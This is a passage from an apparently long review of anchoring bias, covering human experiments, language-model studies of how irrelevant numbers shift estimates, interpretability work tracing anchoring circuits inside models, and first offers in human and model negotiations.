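So the model whose estimates hardly moved in Jhang's experiment can also move all the way to the anchor. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* points out that repeating the anchor may be rational when the quantity is invented, because the anchor is the only information the model has about it. For example, a model asked whether a fictional mine produces more or less than 400 tonnes a year has no better guess than 400.

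This defence depends on how the prompt presents the number. A number with no stated source might be a hint, but the output of a random-number generator gives no information, even about a fictional mine. The model still has to give an answer, though, and without any other basis for a guess, no number is clearly a worse answer than another.

The study also contrasts the model with people, who anchor substantially even when they know something about the answer. But its two sets of questions leave out most of those to which the model partly knows the answer. People in anchoring experiments usually have this kind of partial knowledge. They know that the Mississippi is long, or that Africa has many countries, but not the exact figure. Wilson and colleagues' students who knew roughly how many countries belong to the United Nations did not move towards 1,930 either. A fair comparison needs questions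 about which the model, too, has partial knowledge.

Whether a model answers a question correctly is a poor guide to whether an irrelevant number will move its estimate. Owusu and Feldman, in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested irrelevant numbers on several versions of the Llama and Qwen models. They found that the more confident a model was, the less its estimates moved, and that confidently wrong models moved as little as accurate ones.

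Removing the questions a model answers correctly can therefore leave in questions on which it is confidently wrong. A model that is sure the Mississippi is 1,900 miles long would fail a knowledge test, so the question would stay in the experiment even though the model would ignore the anchor. Researchers could instead ask each question many times without an anchor and keep only the questions on which the answers vary, since a model that gives the same answer every time is unlikely to be moved by an anchor.

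Owusu and Feldman also found that high anchors moved the models more than low ones, so a test that uses only one anchor per question might overstate the average effect if most of its anchors are high. The examples that Huang and colleagues publish from their unrelated-number questions all use numbers well above the true value.

### Other choices that change the result

Psychologists have retold the wheel of fortune experiment so often that a model's training data probably included its results, and may have included the true percentage as well. A model that produces similar numbers may therefore be repeating the published results, which would make the anchoring effect look too large. A model may also recognise the test and give the true percentage, which would make the effect look too small. Because the error could go in either direction, researchers can't correct for it with a simple adjustment.

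*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) uses alternative questions and anchor pairs to reduce this risk. It also measures how an anchor changes the probabilities that a model gives to a set of candidate answers, which can reveal effects that leave the most likely answer unchanged. For instance, a model's most likely answer might stay at 40 while the probability of 60 rises from 5% to 15%. Across six open-source models, the shifts were mostly towards the anchor, but their size varied substantially between models.

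The answer scale can also hide small shifts in a model's estimate. Malberg and colleagues had the models answer on an 11-point percentage scale. If the points are 10 percentage points apart, a model whose estimate rises from 41% to 44% will choose 40% both times, while a rise from 44% to 46% will move its answer from 40% to 50%. A small shift can therefore look like no effect on one question and a large effect on another. A scale also shows the model a range of possible answers before it makes an estimate.

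Open-ended answers avoid this but create outliers. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gpt-oss-120b rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude above it on 3 to 4% of the questions about invented quantities. A few such answers could dominate an average, so the study reports medians and gives the outlier rate separately. A median index near 1 therefore does not mean that the model followed every anchor.

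*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) uses anchoring to show how many choices researchers have when designing and analyzing an experiment. It combines nine models, three system prompts (general instructions that come before the question), three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers in every possible way. This gives 2,430 versions of one experiment, each with its own anchoring index. Researchers who try several versions and publish the most striking one can reach different conclusions about the same models. Preregistration limits this by requiring them to choose a version before seeing the results.

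### Recent models on questions that memory can't answer

Some tasks, such as counting the errors in a new passage, avoid the known-answer problem because the model hasn't seen the material before. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested six models on this task, sometimes including a true or false error count in the prompt. A count that was too low significantly changed how many errors all six models reported. A count that was too high changed the results of the four GPT and Claude models, including GPT-5.4, but did not significantly change those of the two Gemini models. The Gemini models undercounted errors in every condition, so their smaller response to the false counts may not show resistance to anchoring.

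Marking a text is similar, since no correct mark is available from memory. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight models as judges of texts. Seven of them gave lower marks when they received added information that included earlier scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop in points, 0.706. The added information also presented the text as a revision, which had its own effect, so the full drop can't be attributed to the earlier scores.

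Both studies use informative anchors. A user who says that a passage contains three errors may have counted them, and an earlier mark may reflect a careful reading. The results show that recent models use numbers from the prompt when making their own judgments, but not that a random number would have the same effect.

*Value Leakage* (2026) comes closer to an ordinary estimate. In some of its questions, the outcome of a bet about a donation depends on whether the model's answer is above or below a threshold. One comparison used either a low threshold (the 20th percentile) or a high one (the 80th), and the good outcome always required an answer below it. On one of the questions, Claude Opus 4.8, with its reasoning set to high, usually gave much higher answers when the threshold was high. The paper describes this as strong anchoring.

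The bet itself could make answers follow the threshold, even if the number had no anchoring effect. The paper's main finding is that a model's values influence its answers. If the good outcome requires an answer below the threshold, a model whose values favor that outcome has to answer very low when the threshold is low, but can answer much higher when the threshold is high. The threshold might also be informative, since people tend to set bets near plausible values. A random number with no outcome depending on it would avoid both problems.

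Current models' answers to factual questions seem to move little when a random number comes first, though for GPT-6.1 Sol this may be because it has learned the answers. When recent models have no learned answer, their estimates do move toward numbers that look relevant. Whether the leading models' estimates also move toward numbers described as random is still largely untested. Resistance on factual questions may not carry over to real estimates, since gpt-oss-120b had an index near 0 on familiar facts but near 1 on invented quantities.

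## How does the number come to change the estimate?

Psychologists have several explanations for anchoring in people, and recent retests have cast doubt on the two most prominent ones. More than one explanation may be right. Watching a wheel of fortune stop, multiplying in a hurry and copying out five pages of numbers can all pull people's estimates towards a number, but Strack and Mussweiler (1997) point out in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* that they may do so through different mental processes.

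When a developer publishes a language model's parameters, researchers can record the values the model computes on the way to an answer, overwrite some of them, and see whether the answer changes. They can't do this kind of experiment on people. So far they have mainly used it to find which parts of small models carry an anchor's influence, which is a separate question from why the number has any influence.

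### Stopping too soon

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust, but not far enough. Jacowitz and Kahneman later suggested that people fall short because they stop as soon as they reach the edge of the range of answers they would accept. Suppose someone believes that the Mississippi is between 1,000 and 3,000 miles long. If she starts from 70 miles, she moves up and stops near 1,000, but if she starts from 5,000, she moves down and stops near 3,000. Someone who knows more has a narrower range, so the starting point matters less.

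The explanation does not easily account for anchors that are already inside the range of plausible values, because then there is no edge to move to. Strack and Mussweiler give the example of Northcraft and Neale's estate agents, who saw a listing price of $65,900, $71,900, $77,900 or $83,900 for a house that was really listed at $74,900. All four prices were plausible, yet agents who saw higher prices gave higher estimates. However, a listing price is informative about a house's value, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of an irrelevant number.

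Epley and Gilovich defended the adjustment theory by limiting it to anchors that people generate themselves. A person asked for the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, where water freezes, and move down, knowing from the start that 0°C is wrong. When somebody else supplies the number, the person first has to consider whether it might be right, which could set off a different process. For some years psychologists explained the effect of self-generated anchors by adjustment and that of supplied anchors by selective accessibility, the theory described below. They have since dropped this division, partly because of work by Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson in 2010 on whether people also adjust from supplied numbers.

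If adjusting takes time, people in a hurry should stop closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned this idea into a formal model and tested it in four studies with 898 participants. They could not confirm that less time brings estimates closer to the anchor. In two of the studies, people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options so that they could respond faster, and the anchoring effect disappeared. Those two studies are hard to interpret because the new format may have removed the effect regardless of how much time people had.

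Röseler and colleagues conclude that psychologists should discard the current version of the model, in which people move in one direction and stop too early. They still think some form of adjustment is the most promising basis for future research. A version in which people overshoot and come back might still fit their results, and so might one in which adjusting takes only a fraction of a second. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that a second mental task makes anchoring larger, which also fits the idea that adjusting takes effort. But in 2022, Röseler and other colleagues tried to replicate Epley and Gilovich's work and found that mental load made no difference.

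### Facts that fit the anchor

Strack and Mussweiler's alternative, selective accessibility, starts with how people answer the comparative question. Someone who knows the Mississippi's length just compares it with the anchor. Someone asked whether the river is longer or shorter than 25,000 miles only needs to know that no river is that long. But someone who doesn't know the length and is given a plausible anchor has to think about the Mississippi in particular.

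Strack and Mussweiler propose that she does so by testing whether the anchor could be right. For 3,000 miles, she might picture the whole north–south extent of the United States, and for 200 miles, only Louisiana. These thoughts are still fresh when she gives her estimate, so she relies on them more than on other things she knows. Each thought may be accurate, but the anchor determines which ones come to mind.

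If this is right, an anchor should have less effect when the thoughts it prompted no longer fit the question. Strack and Mussweiler tested this in their first study by asking 32 students about the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral, telling them that the anchors were random. Some students, for example, compared the gate's height with 150 or 25 metres, then estimated either its height or its width. When both questions were about the same dimension, estimates after the high anchor were 1.75 standard deviations above those after the low one. When the dimension changed, the gap was only 0.24 standard deviations. The anchors were the same in both cases, so if they had merely stuck in people's minds, the two gaps should have been about the same.

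Their second study changed the object instead. Students compared the Antarctic's mean winter temperature with −20°C or −50°C and then estimated it for either the Antarctic or Hawaii. Another pair of questions asked about the birth years of Aristotle and Kant. Estimates moved towards the anchor for the original object, with a gap of 0.44 standard deviations, and away from it for the other object, with a gap of 0.68. Strack and Mussweiler argue that thoughts about the Antarctic don't apply to Hawaii, so people use them as a point of contrast.

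Both studies had only eight students in each group, which is very few for such influential results. The second study also shows how flexible the theory is, since the same anchor can move an estimate toward the anchor or away from it, depending on how well the activated thoughts represent the new object. Unless researchers can measure in advance how well they do, either result could count as support for the theory.

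The third study, with 67 students in the analysis, measured response times. Some anchors were plausible, such as 49 or 21 metres for the length of a whale, and others were absurd, such as 900 metres or 20 centimetres. The plausible ones should make people think harder about the whale during the comparison, and so leave less work for the estimate. The response times fit this. Converted back from the logarithms in the paper (taking these as natural logs of milliseconds), the typical times were roughly:

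| | Comparative question | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible anchor | 7.2 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| Implausible anchor | 6.5 seconds | 6.6 seconds |

When the anchor was plausible, people who took longer over the comparison tended to make the estimate faster, though the correlation was weak (r = −.21). There was no such relationship when the anchor was implausible.

These response times suggest that people do some of the thinking for their estimate while answering the comparative question. They don't show that this thinking leans towards the anchor, which is the theory's distinctive claim, because a person who thought about whales in a balanced way would also answer the second question faster.

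Bahník and Strack (2016) provide later support in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*. They reasoned that a comparison should have no extra influence if it only brings to mind information that the request for an estimate would have brought to mind anyway, and they found no anchoring effect in such cases.

More direct tests have not supported the theory. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) tried to repeat a result from Mussweiler and Strack's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* (2000). They treated the original test as a distinctive sign of selective accessibility. They found no evidence for selective accessibility in four experiments that used this test or in a fifth that used a different method.

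Bahník, who had worked with Strack on the supportive study, later also got a negative result. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (2021), people compared something with an anchor and then named an example from the same category. If the comparison makes cases that fit the anchor easier to think of, people should have named higher-valued examples after a high anchor, but they did not.

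The failed tests are evidence against one step in the selective accessibility theory, not against the anchoring effect itself. In that step, comparing a thing with a number brings to mind thoughts that fit the number. This is also what most clearly separates the theory from its rivals, so the theory has weaker support than its long influence would suggest.

### A stray number, a stretched scale or a hint

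Wilson and colleagues had participants copy out numbers without asking them to compare the numbers with anything, so it is hard to see how a comparison could have selected the facts they thought of. A simpler explanation is number priming, in which the number stays active in memory and comes to mind as a possible answer when the person looks for one.

Priming requires only that a number be active in someone's mind, so numbers on football shirts should shift people's estimates, but the evidence that they do has not held up. Priming also doesn't explain why an anchor for the gate's height loses most of its effect when people estimate the width. At most, it seems to account for the small and unreliable effects that remain when people aren't asked a comparative question.

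Frederick and Mochon proposed that anchors distort the response scale. On this view, the person's impression of the object stays the same and only the number she attaches to it changes. Someone who has just compared a suitcase with 5 pounds may feel that 30 pounds sounds heavy, and so give a lower estimate even though the suitcase seems as heavy to her as before.

This explains why an anchor in calories didn't affect estimates of fat in grams, because the two use different scales. Brewer and colleagues also prefer this explanation for why their physicians' treatment plans didn't change. But in Strack and Mussweiler's first study, height and width were both measured in metres, so a distorted sense of metres should have carried over from one to the other, yet most of the effect did not carry over.

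People may also read the number as a hint from the questioner. Chapman and Johnson raised this possibility, and it probably contributes whenever an experimenter gives an anchor without saying where it came from. This explanation is weaker for absurd anchors. Strack and Mussweiler asked whether the river Elbe is longer or shorter than 45,000 km and whether Einstein first visited the United States before or after 1215. Nobody could sensibly take these numbers as hints, but the implausible anchors moved estimates at least as much as the plausible ones.

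People might take even an absurd number as a hint about whether the answer is high or low. They could reason, for example, that nobody would mention 45,000 km when asking about a short river. But it is harder to see a hint in a number they drew from a bag themselves, and people who say their anchor was uninformative still move their estimates towards it. Taking the number as a hint may therefore enlarge many published effects, but it may not be necessary for any of them.

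### What an honest person could report

These explanations lead to different expectations about the reasons people give. Someone who deliberately adjusted could say that she started from 65%, thought it was too high and came down. Someone who took the number as a hint could also say so, and would probably offer it as a good reason for her answer.

Under selective accessibility, a person can easily leave the number out of her reasons without being dishonest. Suppose that after considering 3,000 miles as the length of the Mississippi, she remembers that the river runs almost the whole length of the United States, and gives that as her reason for a high estimate. The fact is true, she believes it is relevant, and it did contribute to her answer, so she has no need to mention the 3,000. To notice the number's influence, she would have to know that a question about 200 miles would have made her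 think of Louisiana instead, but she was never asked that question and has no such thoughts to compare.

A sincere and accurate reason can still leave out something that shaped the estimate. Checking whether the stated facts are true, or whether the person relied on them, would not reveal the omission.

Selective accessibility also implies that people who see a high anchor should give different reasons from people who see a low one. Researchers could test this by collecting reasons from both groups, removing any mention of the anchors, and asking other people to estimate from the reasons alone. If those estimates also differed in the direction of the anchors, the reasons would account for part of the effect. Bahník did not find different examples, which suggests that the difference in reasons may be small or absent.

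If the bare number or a distorted scale changes the estimate, the two groups might give exactly the same reasons. One person would say that the Mississippi is a long river and answer 300 miles, and another would say the same and answer 1,500. The reason would explain why each person chose a number she considered large, but not why the two numbers were so far apart. Neither person would have been aware of any influence to report.

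### What an anchor does to a model's probabilities

Researchers can examine the probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers, as well as the answer it gives. An answer is made up of tokens, which are words or fragments of text, and multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. In practice, researchers add the natural logarithms of these probabilities instead, which avoids very small numbers, and call the sum a log-probability. If an answer's log-probability rises by 0.69, the answer has become about twice as likely.

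*Anchors in the Machine* applies this to the answers "0%" to "100%". After computing a log-probability for each of the 101 answers, it rescales the probabilities to add up to one and takes the average, weighting each answer by its probability:

expected answer = 0 × p(0%) + 1 × p(1%) + … + 100 × p(100%)

The paper computes this after a low anchor and after a high one that is always 55 points higher. The questions follow the wheel of fortune format but replace African countries with other groups, such as Asian or French-speaking countries. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift was 7.17 percentage points across six small models, the largest of which has 7 billion parameters. Dividing by 55 gives an index of about 0.13, compared with 0.36 for the people who watched the wheel. The paper cautions that the two figures summarise different things, because the human figure comes from many people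 answering a single question.

To find out how much each part of the prompt contributes, the paper borrows a measure from the study of voting power, the Banzhaf value. It treats the prompt as a team of four parts: the opening scene, the comparative question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor itself. The other three parts can be present or absent in eight combinations. For each combination, the paper measures how much adding the anchor changes an answer's log-probability, and then averages the eight changes:

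anchor's contribution = (1/8) × sum of [log-probability with the anchor − log-probability without it]

It then averages this contribution over all 101 answers and compares the averages for the high and low anchors. In Gemma-2B and Phi-2, the contribution was generally larger for the high anchor, and the expected answers rose too. In GPT-Neo-125M, the expected answers also usually rose, but the contribution was often smaller.

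Averaging over the 101 answers could explain the conflict, because the average hides which answers gained. Suppose that replacing 10 with 65 raises the anchor's contribution by 1 for every answer above 50% and lowers it by 1 for every answer below. The model would move strongly towards higher answers, but the gains and losses would cancel, so the attribution measure would show no change. The measure therefore provides little evidence about what pulls an estimate towards a number. The paper does not claim to have found an internal mechanism.

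### Restoring one piece at a time

Activation patching examines the internal process more directly. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, which compute lists of numbers called activations. Attention modules move information between tokens, and feed-forward networks process the information at each token separately. Patching changes a particular activation to test whether it affects the output.

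Huang and colleagues ran each prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processed the prompt normally and they saved its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the starting values of selected tokens, such as the anchor or the subject of the question. This disturbed the model's prediction.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer.

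If putting back a single activation brings the prediction much closer to the clean one, that activation matters. Huang and colleagues measured closeness with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ:

importance = divergence of corrupted run from clean run − divergence of restored run from clean run

For illustration, if noise raises the divergence to 2.0 and restoring one activation brings it down to 0.5, that activation scores 1.5.

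They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten questions that had already shown anchoring, six with the standard two steps and four with unrelated numbers. In the two-step questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered in the attention modules, but only before the middle layers. In the feed-forward networks, they mattered less than the subject of the second question. The model's own answer to the comparative question hardly mattered. The unrelated numbers mattered somewhat, but again less than the subject of the question, and rarely in the higher layers.

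Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring in language models is shallow and partly resembles selective accessibility, but their experiment supports neither conclusion very well. Attention moves information between tokens, so by the middle layers the anchor's influence may have moved to other positions. Restoring the activation at the anchor's position would then do little, even if the number still had a strong effect elsewhere in the model. The experiment also doesn't test whether the anchor makes facts that fit it more available to the model, which is what selective accessibility claims.

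Adding noise to a token also shows only that the model uses the token for some purpose, which may not be anchoring. A more direct test of anchoring would swap a high anchor for a low one and trace the difference in the estimate.

### Tracing the route through the model

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) took 100 questions from a public collection of human anchoring studies and turned each into a multiple-choice question with nine possible answers, including the true value, a low anchor and a high anchor. Before each question, they added a sentence about a slot machine that had stopped on one of the two anchors. In the control version, they replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length in tokens.

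Owusu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The models answered with a letter, and the options were shuffled so that a preference for a particular letter would not distort the results. This also meant that to give an anchored answer, a model had to connect the number with the letter of the matching option rather than just repeat the number.

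All four models' answers moved in the expected directions, but by very different amounts. The table shows the average answer's shift from the control as a share of the range of options. The total is roughly comparable to an anchoring index because the options spanned the distance between the anchors.

| Model | After the low anchor | After the high anchor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | −0.112 | +0.134 | 0.25 |
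| Qwen, instruction-tuned | −0.141 | +0.202 | 0.34 |
| Llama, base | −0.035 | +0.042 | 0.08 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | −0.063 | +0.023 | 0.09 |

Because the list of options includes the anchor as a possible answer, this isn't basic anchoring in Wilson and colleagues' sense, even though the slot machine has nothing to do with the question. The effect also depends on the number of options. The instruction-tuned Qwen model's answers moved in both expected directions on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two.

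To trace the effect, Owusu and colleagues needed a single number that the anchor would change. They used the gap between two logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities:

m = logit(correct answer) − logit(anchor answer)

A fall of 1 in m divides the odds of the correct answer over the anchor by about 2.7. In every model, m was lower on average after the slot machine sentence than after the control. The correlation between the change in m and the shift in the average answer ranged from 0.75 for the base Llama model after high anchors down to 0.18 for the instruction-tuned one. In that last case, results about m may reveal little about anchoring as a whole.

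The next step treats the model as a network of components, such as attention modules and feed-forward networks, with connections that carry information between them. Owusu and colleagues estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in m and ranked them all. They then kept only the top-ranked connections, called a circuit, and tested whether those were enough to undo the anchor's effect. The connections in the circuit kept their values from the control prompt, while everything else took its values from the anchored prompt. The share of the effect undone is called faithfulness:

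faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m when anchored) / (m in the control − m when anchored)

Suppose m is 3 in the control and 1 after the anchor. If keeping the circuit at its control values raises m to 2.6, the circuit's faithfulness is (2.6 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.8.

Circuits made of connections were much more faithful than circuits made of whole components. On a score that combines faithfulness across circuit sizes, with a maximum of 1, the best method for ranking connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while the equivalent method for components scored between 0.60 and 0.71. Anchoring doesn't seem to come from a single module that researchers could switch off.

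Low and high anchors mostly affected the estimate through the same connections within a model. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections for low anchors were also in the top 5% for high anchors, and a circuit found with low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. The important connections were less consistent across training. In the base Qwen model, its own top 5% of connections undid 92% of the low anchor's effect, but the top 5% found in its instruction-tuned version undid only 29%.

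In the Llama models, the important connections in these routes started mostly in earlier layers, which agrees with what Huang and colleagues found in one of the same models. In the Qwen models, they started in the middle and later layers, so anchoring doesn't begin mainly in early layers in every language model.

Researchers found these circuits by comparing a number with a string of Xs, so the models may use the same circuits for any number in a prompt. That would explain why low and high anchors share them. To find out whether the models process irrelevant numbers differently, researchers would need to compare these circuits with those for a useful number, such as a correct hint. If they were the same, blocking them would reduce anchoring but might also stop the models from using useful numbers.

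### Confidence

A model's confidence helps explain when a number will affect its estimate. Owusu and Feldman found that confident models resisted anchors and models with low confidence were susceptible to them, whether or not their answers were accurate.

The way models turn logits into probabilities may explain part of this. If a model is undecided between two answers, its own and the anchor, each has a probability of 50%, and raising the anchor's logit by 1 raises its probability to 73%. If the logit of the model's own answer starts 5 higher, the same increase raises the anchor's probability only from 0.7% to 1.8%. The same increase in the logit therefore moves the unsure model by 23 percentage points and the confident one by about one.

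In Owusu and colleagues' multiple-choice task, instruction tuning increased the Qwen model's average shift, but the share of questions on which its answers moved in both expected directions fell from 93% to 66%. That could happen if tuning makes a model's answers harder to shift on some questions but not on others, though the experiment didn't test this.

People also tend to move further toward an anchor when they are less sure, as students in Wilson and colleagues' study did when they knew little about the United Nations. This resemblance is weak evidence that people and models share a mechanism, because nearly every explanation of human anchoring predicts it. People who know less accept a wider range of answers, so they can stop adjusting sooner. They also have fewer firm facts to compete with those the anchor brings to mind, and more reason to take the anchor as a hint. In a language model,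 the arithmetic of logits predicts the same pattern without any of these processes.

The measures of certainty aren't equivalent either. The students rated their own knowledge, while a model's confidence comes from its probabilities.

Strack and Mussweiler's experiments would make a more informative comparison. Researchers could ask a model to compare a building's height with an anchor and then estimate its width, as the original did with the Brandenburg Gate, but using buildings whose dimensions the model doesn't know. If anchoring largely disappeared when the dimension changed, number priming would be a less likely explanation for the model's behaviour. Researchers could then look inside the model to see whether the comparison had made facts that fit the anchor more available. It would be just as useful to repeat the human experiment with far more than eight people per group, because the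 original is too small to be sure what result the model should match.

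## Do opening offers anchor negotiations between people and between models?

Opening offers strongly predict final prices in negotiations between people and between language models. Part of this effect is reasonable rather than biased, because an opening offer is an informative anchor. A seller who asks $9,000 for a car reveals something about the price she wants, and perhaps about what the car is worth. A buyer who then pays more than he had planned may be responding sensibly to that information.

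### When following an offer is reasonable

Negotiators usually don't know each other's reservation price, the worst price a party will accept before walking away. A buyer wants to pay as little above the seller's reservation price as possible, and Oesch and Galinsky point out in *First offers in negotiations* that he can use the opening offer to estimate it. Suppose sellers in some market usually ask for 20% more than their reservation price. A buyer who hears $6,000 should guess that the seller would accept $5,000, and a buyer who hears $7,200 should guess $6,000. An extra $1,200 in the opening offer therefore raises an unbiased buyer's estimate by $1,000.

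Some language models reveal even more when they play the seller. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models bargained over a price, and any deal between $225,000 and $235,000 was acceptable to both sides. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini disclosed their reservation prices, the lowest they would accept, in early offers, so a buyer would have been right to consider those offers closely.

The person making an offer matters as well as the number. Oesch and Galinsky cite evidence that people with good alternatives, such as a rival bid, are more likely to open the negotiation. Such people would tend to get better deals even if opening had no effect. Similarly, a seller who knows that her car is in excellent condition may both open high and refuse to come down.

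Researchers can remove this problem by setting the opening offer at random. But the recipient doesn't know the offer is random, so they still have good reason to treat it as evidence. To separate a mistake from reasonable inference, researchers also have to make the offer uninformative, for example by telling the recipient that it is random or by revealing the other side's reservation price and alternatives.

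*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating models, partly separates the counterpart's first offer from its reservation price. It randomises how harsh the offer is relative to that price and hides the harshness from the model, so two counterparts with the same reservation price can open at different prices. The offer still carries some information, so a model that responds to it isn't necessarily making an error.

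### Opening offers between people

The best-known experiments on this question are in Galinsky and Mussweiler's *First offers as anchors* (2001). In all three, the side that made the first offer got the better deal, whether it was the buyer or the seller. The first offer also strongly predicted the final price. According to Oesch and Galinsky, it explained over half of the variation in prices among experienced managers who negotiated without special instructions, which implies a correlation above .7.

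Galinsky and Mussweiler also had some recipients of the opening offer focus on information that conflicted with it. These recipients thought about the opponent's alternatives in one experiment, the opponent's reservation price in another, and their own target price in the third. The advantage of making the first offer disappeared in all three experiments.

Galinsky and Mussweiler explained this by selective accessibility, meaning that a high offer brings the item's good features to mind and a low offer brings up its flaws. In HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, Galinsky gives the example of mechanics who saw a low number and concentrated on a car's worn belts and ailing clutch rather than its low mileage.

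But the results also fit a buyer who reasonably treats the offer as evidence of the seller's reservation price. Thinking about her alternatives gives him a second way to estimate that price, so he has less need to rely on her offer. He learns nothing about the seller by thinking about his own target, but it may make him bargain harder.

Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, pooled 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. They excluded anchors such as random numbers and third-party estimates, so their results cover only offers that one side made to the other. A positive effect in the table is good for the person who opens, and the last column gives the range where they expect about 80% of true effects to fall.

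| Comparison | Studies | Average effect (Hedges' g) | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the deal, moving first or second | 28 | 0.42 | −0.32 to 1.16 |
| Value of the deal, ambitious or moderate first offer | 38 | 1.14 | −0.12 to 2.40 |
| Reaching a deal, ambitious or moderate first offer | 7 | −0.42 | −0.83 to −0.01 |
| Recipient's satisfaction, ambitious or moderate first offer | 15 | −0.40 | −0.64 to −0.17 |

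IMD's *The start of the deal* restates the first two results as percentages. First movers come out ahead in roughly 60% of negotiations, and ambitious offers lead to better outcomes than moderate ones about 75% of the time.

Petrowsky and colleagues also found a correlation of .62 between the first offer and the value of the deal. First offers therefore accounted for 38% of the variation in deal value, much less than in Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments.

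The effect of 1.14 comes from experiments in which researchers set the first offer, so it is evidence that making an ambitious offer gets a negotiator a better deal. It doesn't show how much of the effect is due to errors of judgment, because a recipient may sensibly concede more if they take an ambitious offer as a sign that the person making it has other options.

The effects were smaller in negotiations with more issues. A job candidate who opens by asking for a particular city, for example, may reveal that she wants the same city as the recruiter. The recruiter can then pretend that agreeing to it is a concession and ask for something in return.

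Petrowsky and colleagues also ran two preregistered experiments with 2,121 participants to compare eight possible explanations. Selective accessibility accounted for the first offer's effect on counteroffers, while anger accounted for failed negotiations and dissatisfaction. This gives some support to selective accessibility, which has done badly in recent tests outside negotiation. However, a buyer who took a high price as a sign of quality would also think of the item's good features, so such thoughts don't show bias.

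### When an ambitious offer backfires

Ambitious offers led to more impasses, the researchers' term for negotiations that end without a deal. The effect in the table, −0.42, corresponds to roughly double the odds of an impasse on the usual conversion. For example, if 10% of negotiations failed after a moderate offer, about 19% would fail after an ambitious one. The ambitious negotiator would then have to gain about 11% more from each completed deal to break even. These figures are rough, because only seven studies measured impasses and the statistical method works best with at least ten.

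Leaving out impasses can also exaggerate anchoring. Suppose half of a seller's potential buyers can pay up to $8,000 and the other half up to $12,000. If she opens at $15,000 and many of the poorer buyers walk away, the average price of her completed deals will rise even if her offer didn't persuade anyone to pay more.

*When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, from the Harvard Program on Negotiation, includes a similar objection from Max Bazerman, a professor at Harvard Business School. He notes that some studies excluded impasses and that people in experiments may be more eager to reach a deal than negotiators elsewhere. Petrowsky and colleagues' separate estimate for impasses addresses only the first point.

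*Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026) reports the same trade-off among participants who bargained over how an entrepreneur and two investors would divide the proceeds. Participants who made more aggressive opening offers were less likely to reach an agreement, but got a better share when they did. They chose their own offers, so both results may partly reflect tougher negotiators opening more aggressively.

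The drawbacks of making an ambitious first offer can build up over several negotiations. In *Winning a battle but losing the war* (2014), Maaravi and colleagues studied people who learned to move first and ask for a lot. According to *Buyers, Maybe Moving Second Is Not That Bad After All*, their counterparts were less satisfied and less willing to negotiate with them again. In a simulated market, those who moved first also made lower overall profits, because their negotiations took longer and failed more often.

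An offer can also be too extreme to have much influence. Oesch and Galinsky describe an experiment in which the best opening offers were outside the range that both sides would accept, but not so far outside that the recipient ignored them.

Field evidence is harder to interpret. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* describes an experiment in which researchers made 3,586 offers to sellers on eBay. The sellers accepted 1,550, rejected 644 and countered 1,392. They accepted higher offers more often, but they would do that without anchoring, so the acceptance rate can't show it. Lower counteroffers in response to lower offers, from otherwise similar sellers, would be better evidence. Even then, the buyer's offer wouldn't be the first number in the negotiation, since the seller had already posted a price.

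### Simulated sales between models

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had one language model sell a product to another. They took 161 products from a collection of online bargaining dialogues, each with a target price for the seller and a lower one for the buyer. The models saw only their own targets. Each also received a randomly chosen personality, and they exchanged up to 20 messages. Takenami and colleagues ran two negotiations per product in each of three conditions:

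- In the baseline, neither model received instructions about anchoring.
- In the anchoring condition, the seller's prompt explained the anchoring effect and told it to open above its target price.
- In the informed condition, the buyer's prompt also described the seller's tactic and suggested ways to resist it.

They measured how well the buyer did with this formula:

buyer's utility = (maximum price − agreed price) / (maximum price − buyer's target price)

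The maximum was 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. A buyer scored 1 for paying its target, 0 for paying the maximum, and less than 0 for paying more. Takenami and colleagues used the maximum only for scoring and never told the buyer about it.

The scores are easier to read when converted back into prices. Here, 0% means the average price equalled the buyer's target, and 100% means it equalled the seller's. The same model played both roles.

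| Model | Baseline | Seller told to anchor | Buyer also informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 | 69% | 97% | 83% |

All the differences between conditions were statistically significant. The instruction to anchor clearly helped the sellers, but because it told them to use anchoring to gain an advantage, it may also have made them bargain harder after the opening offer.

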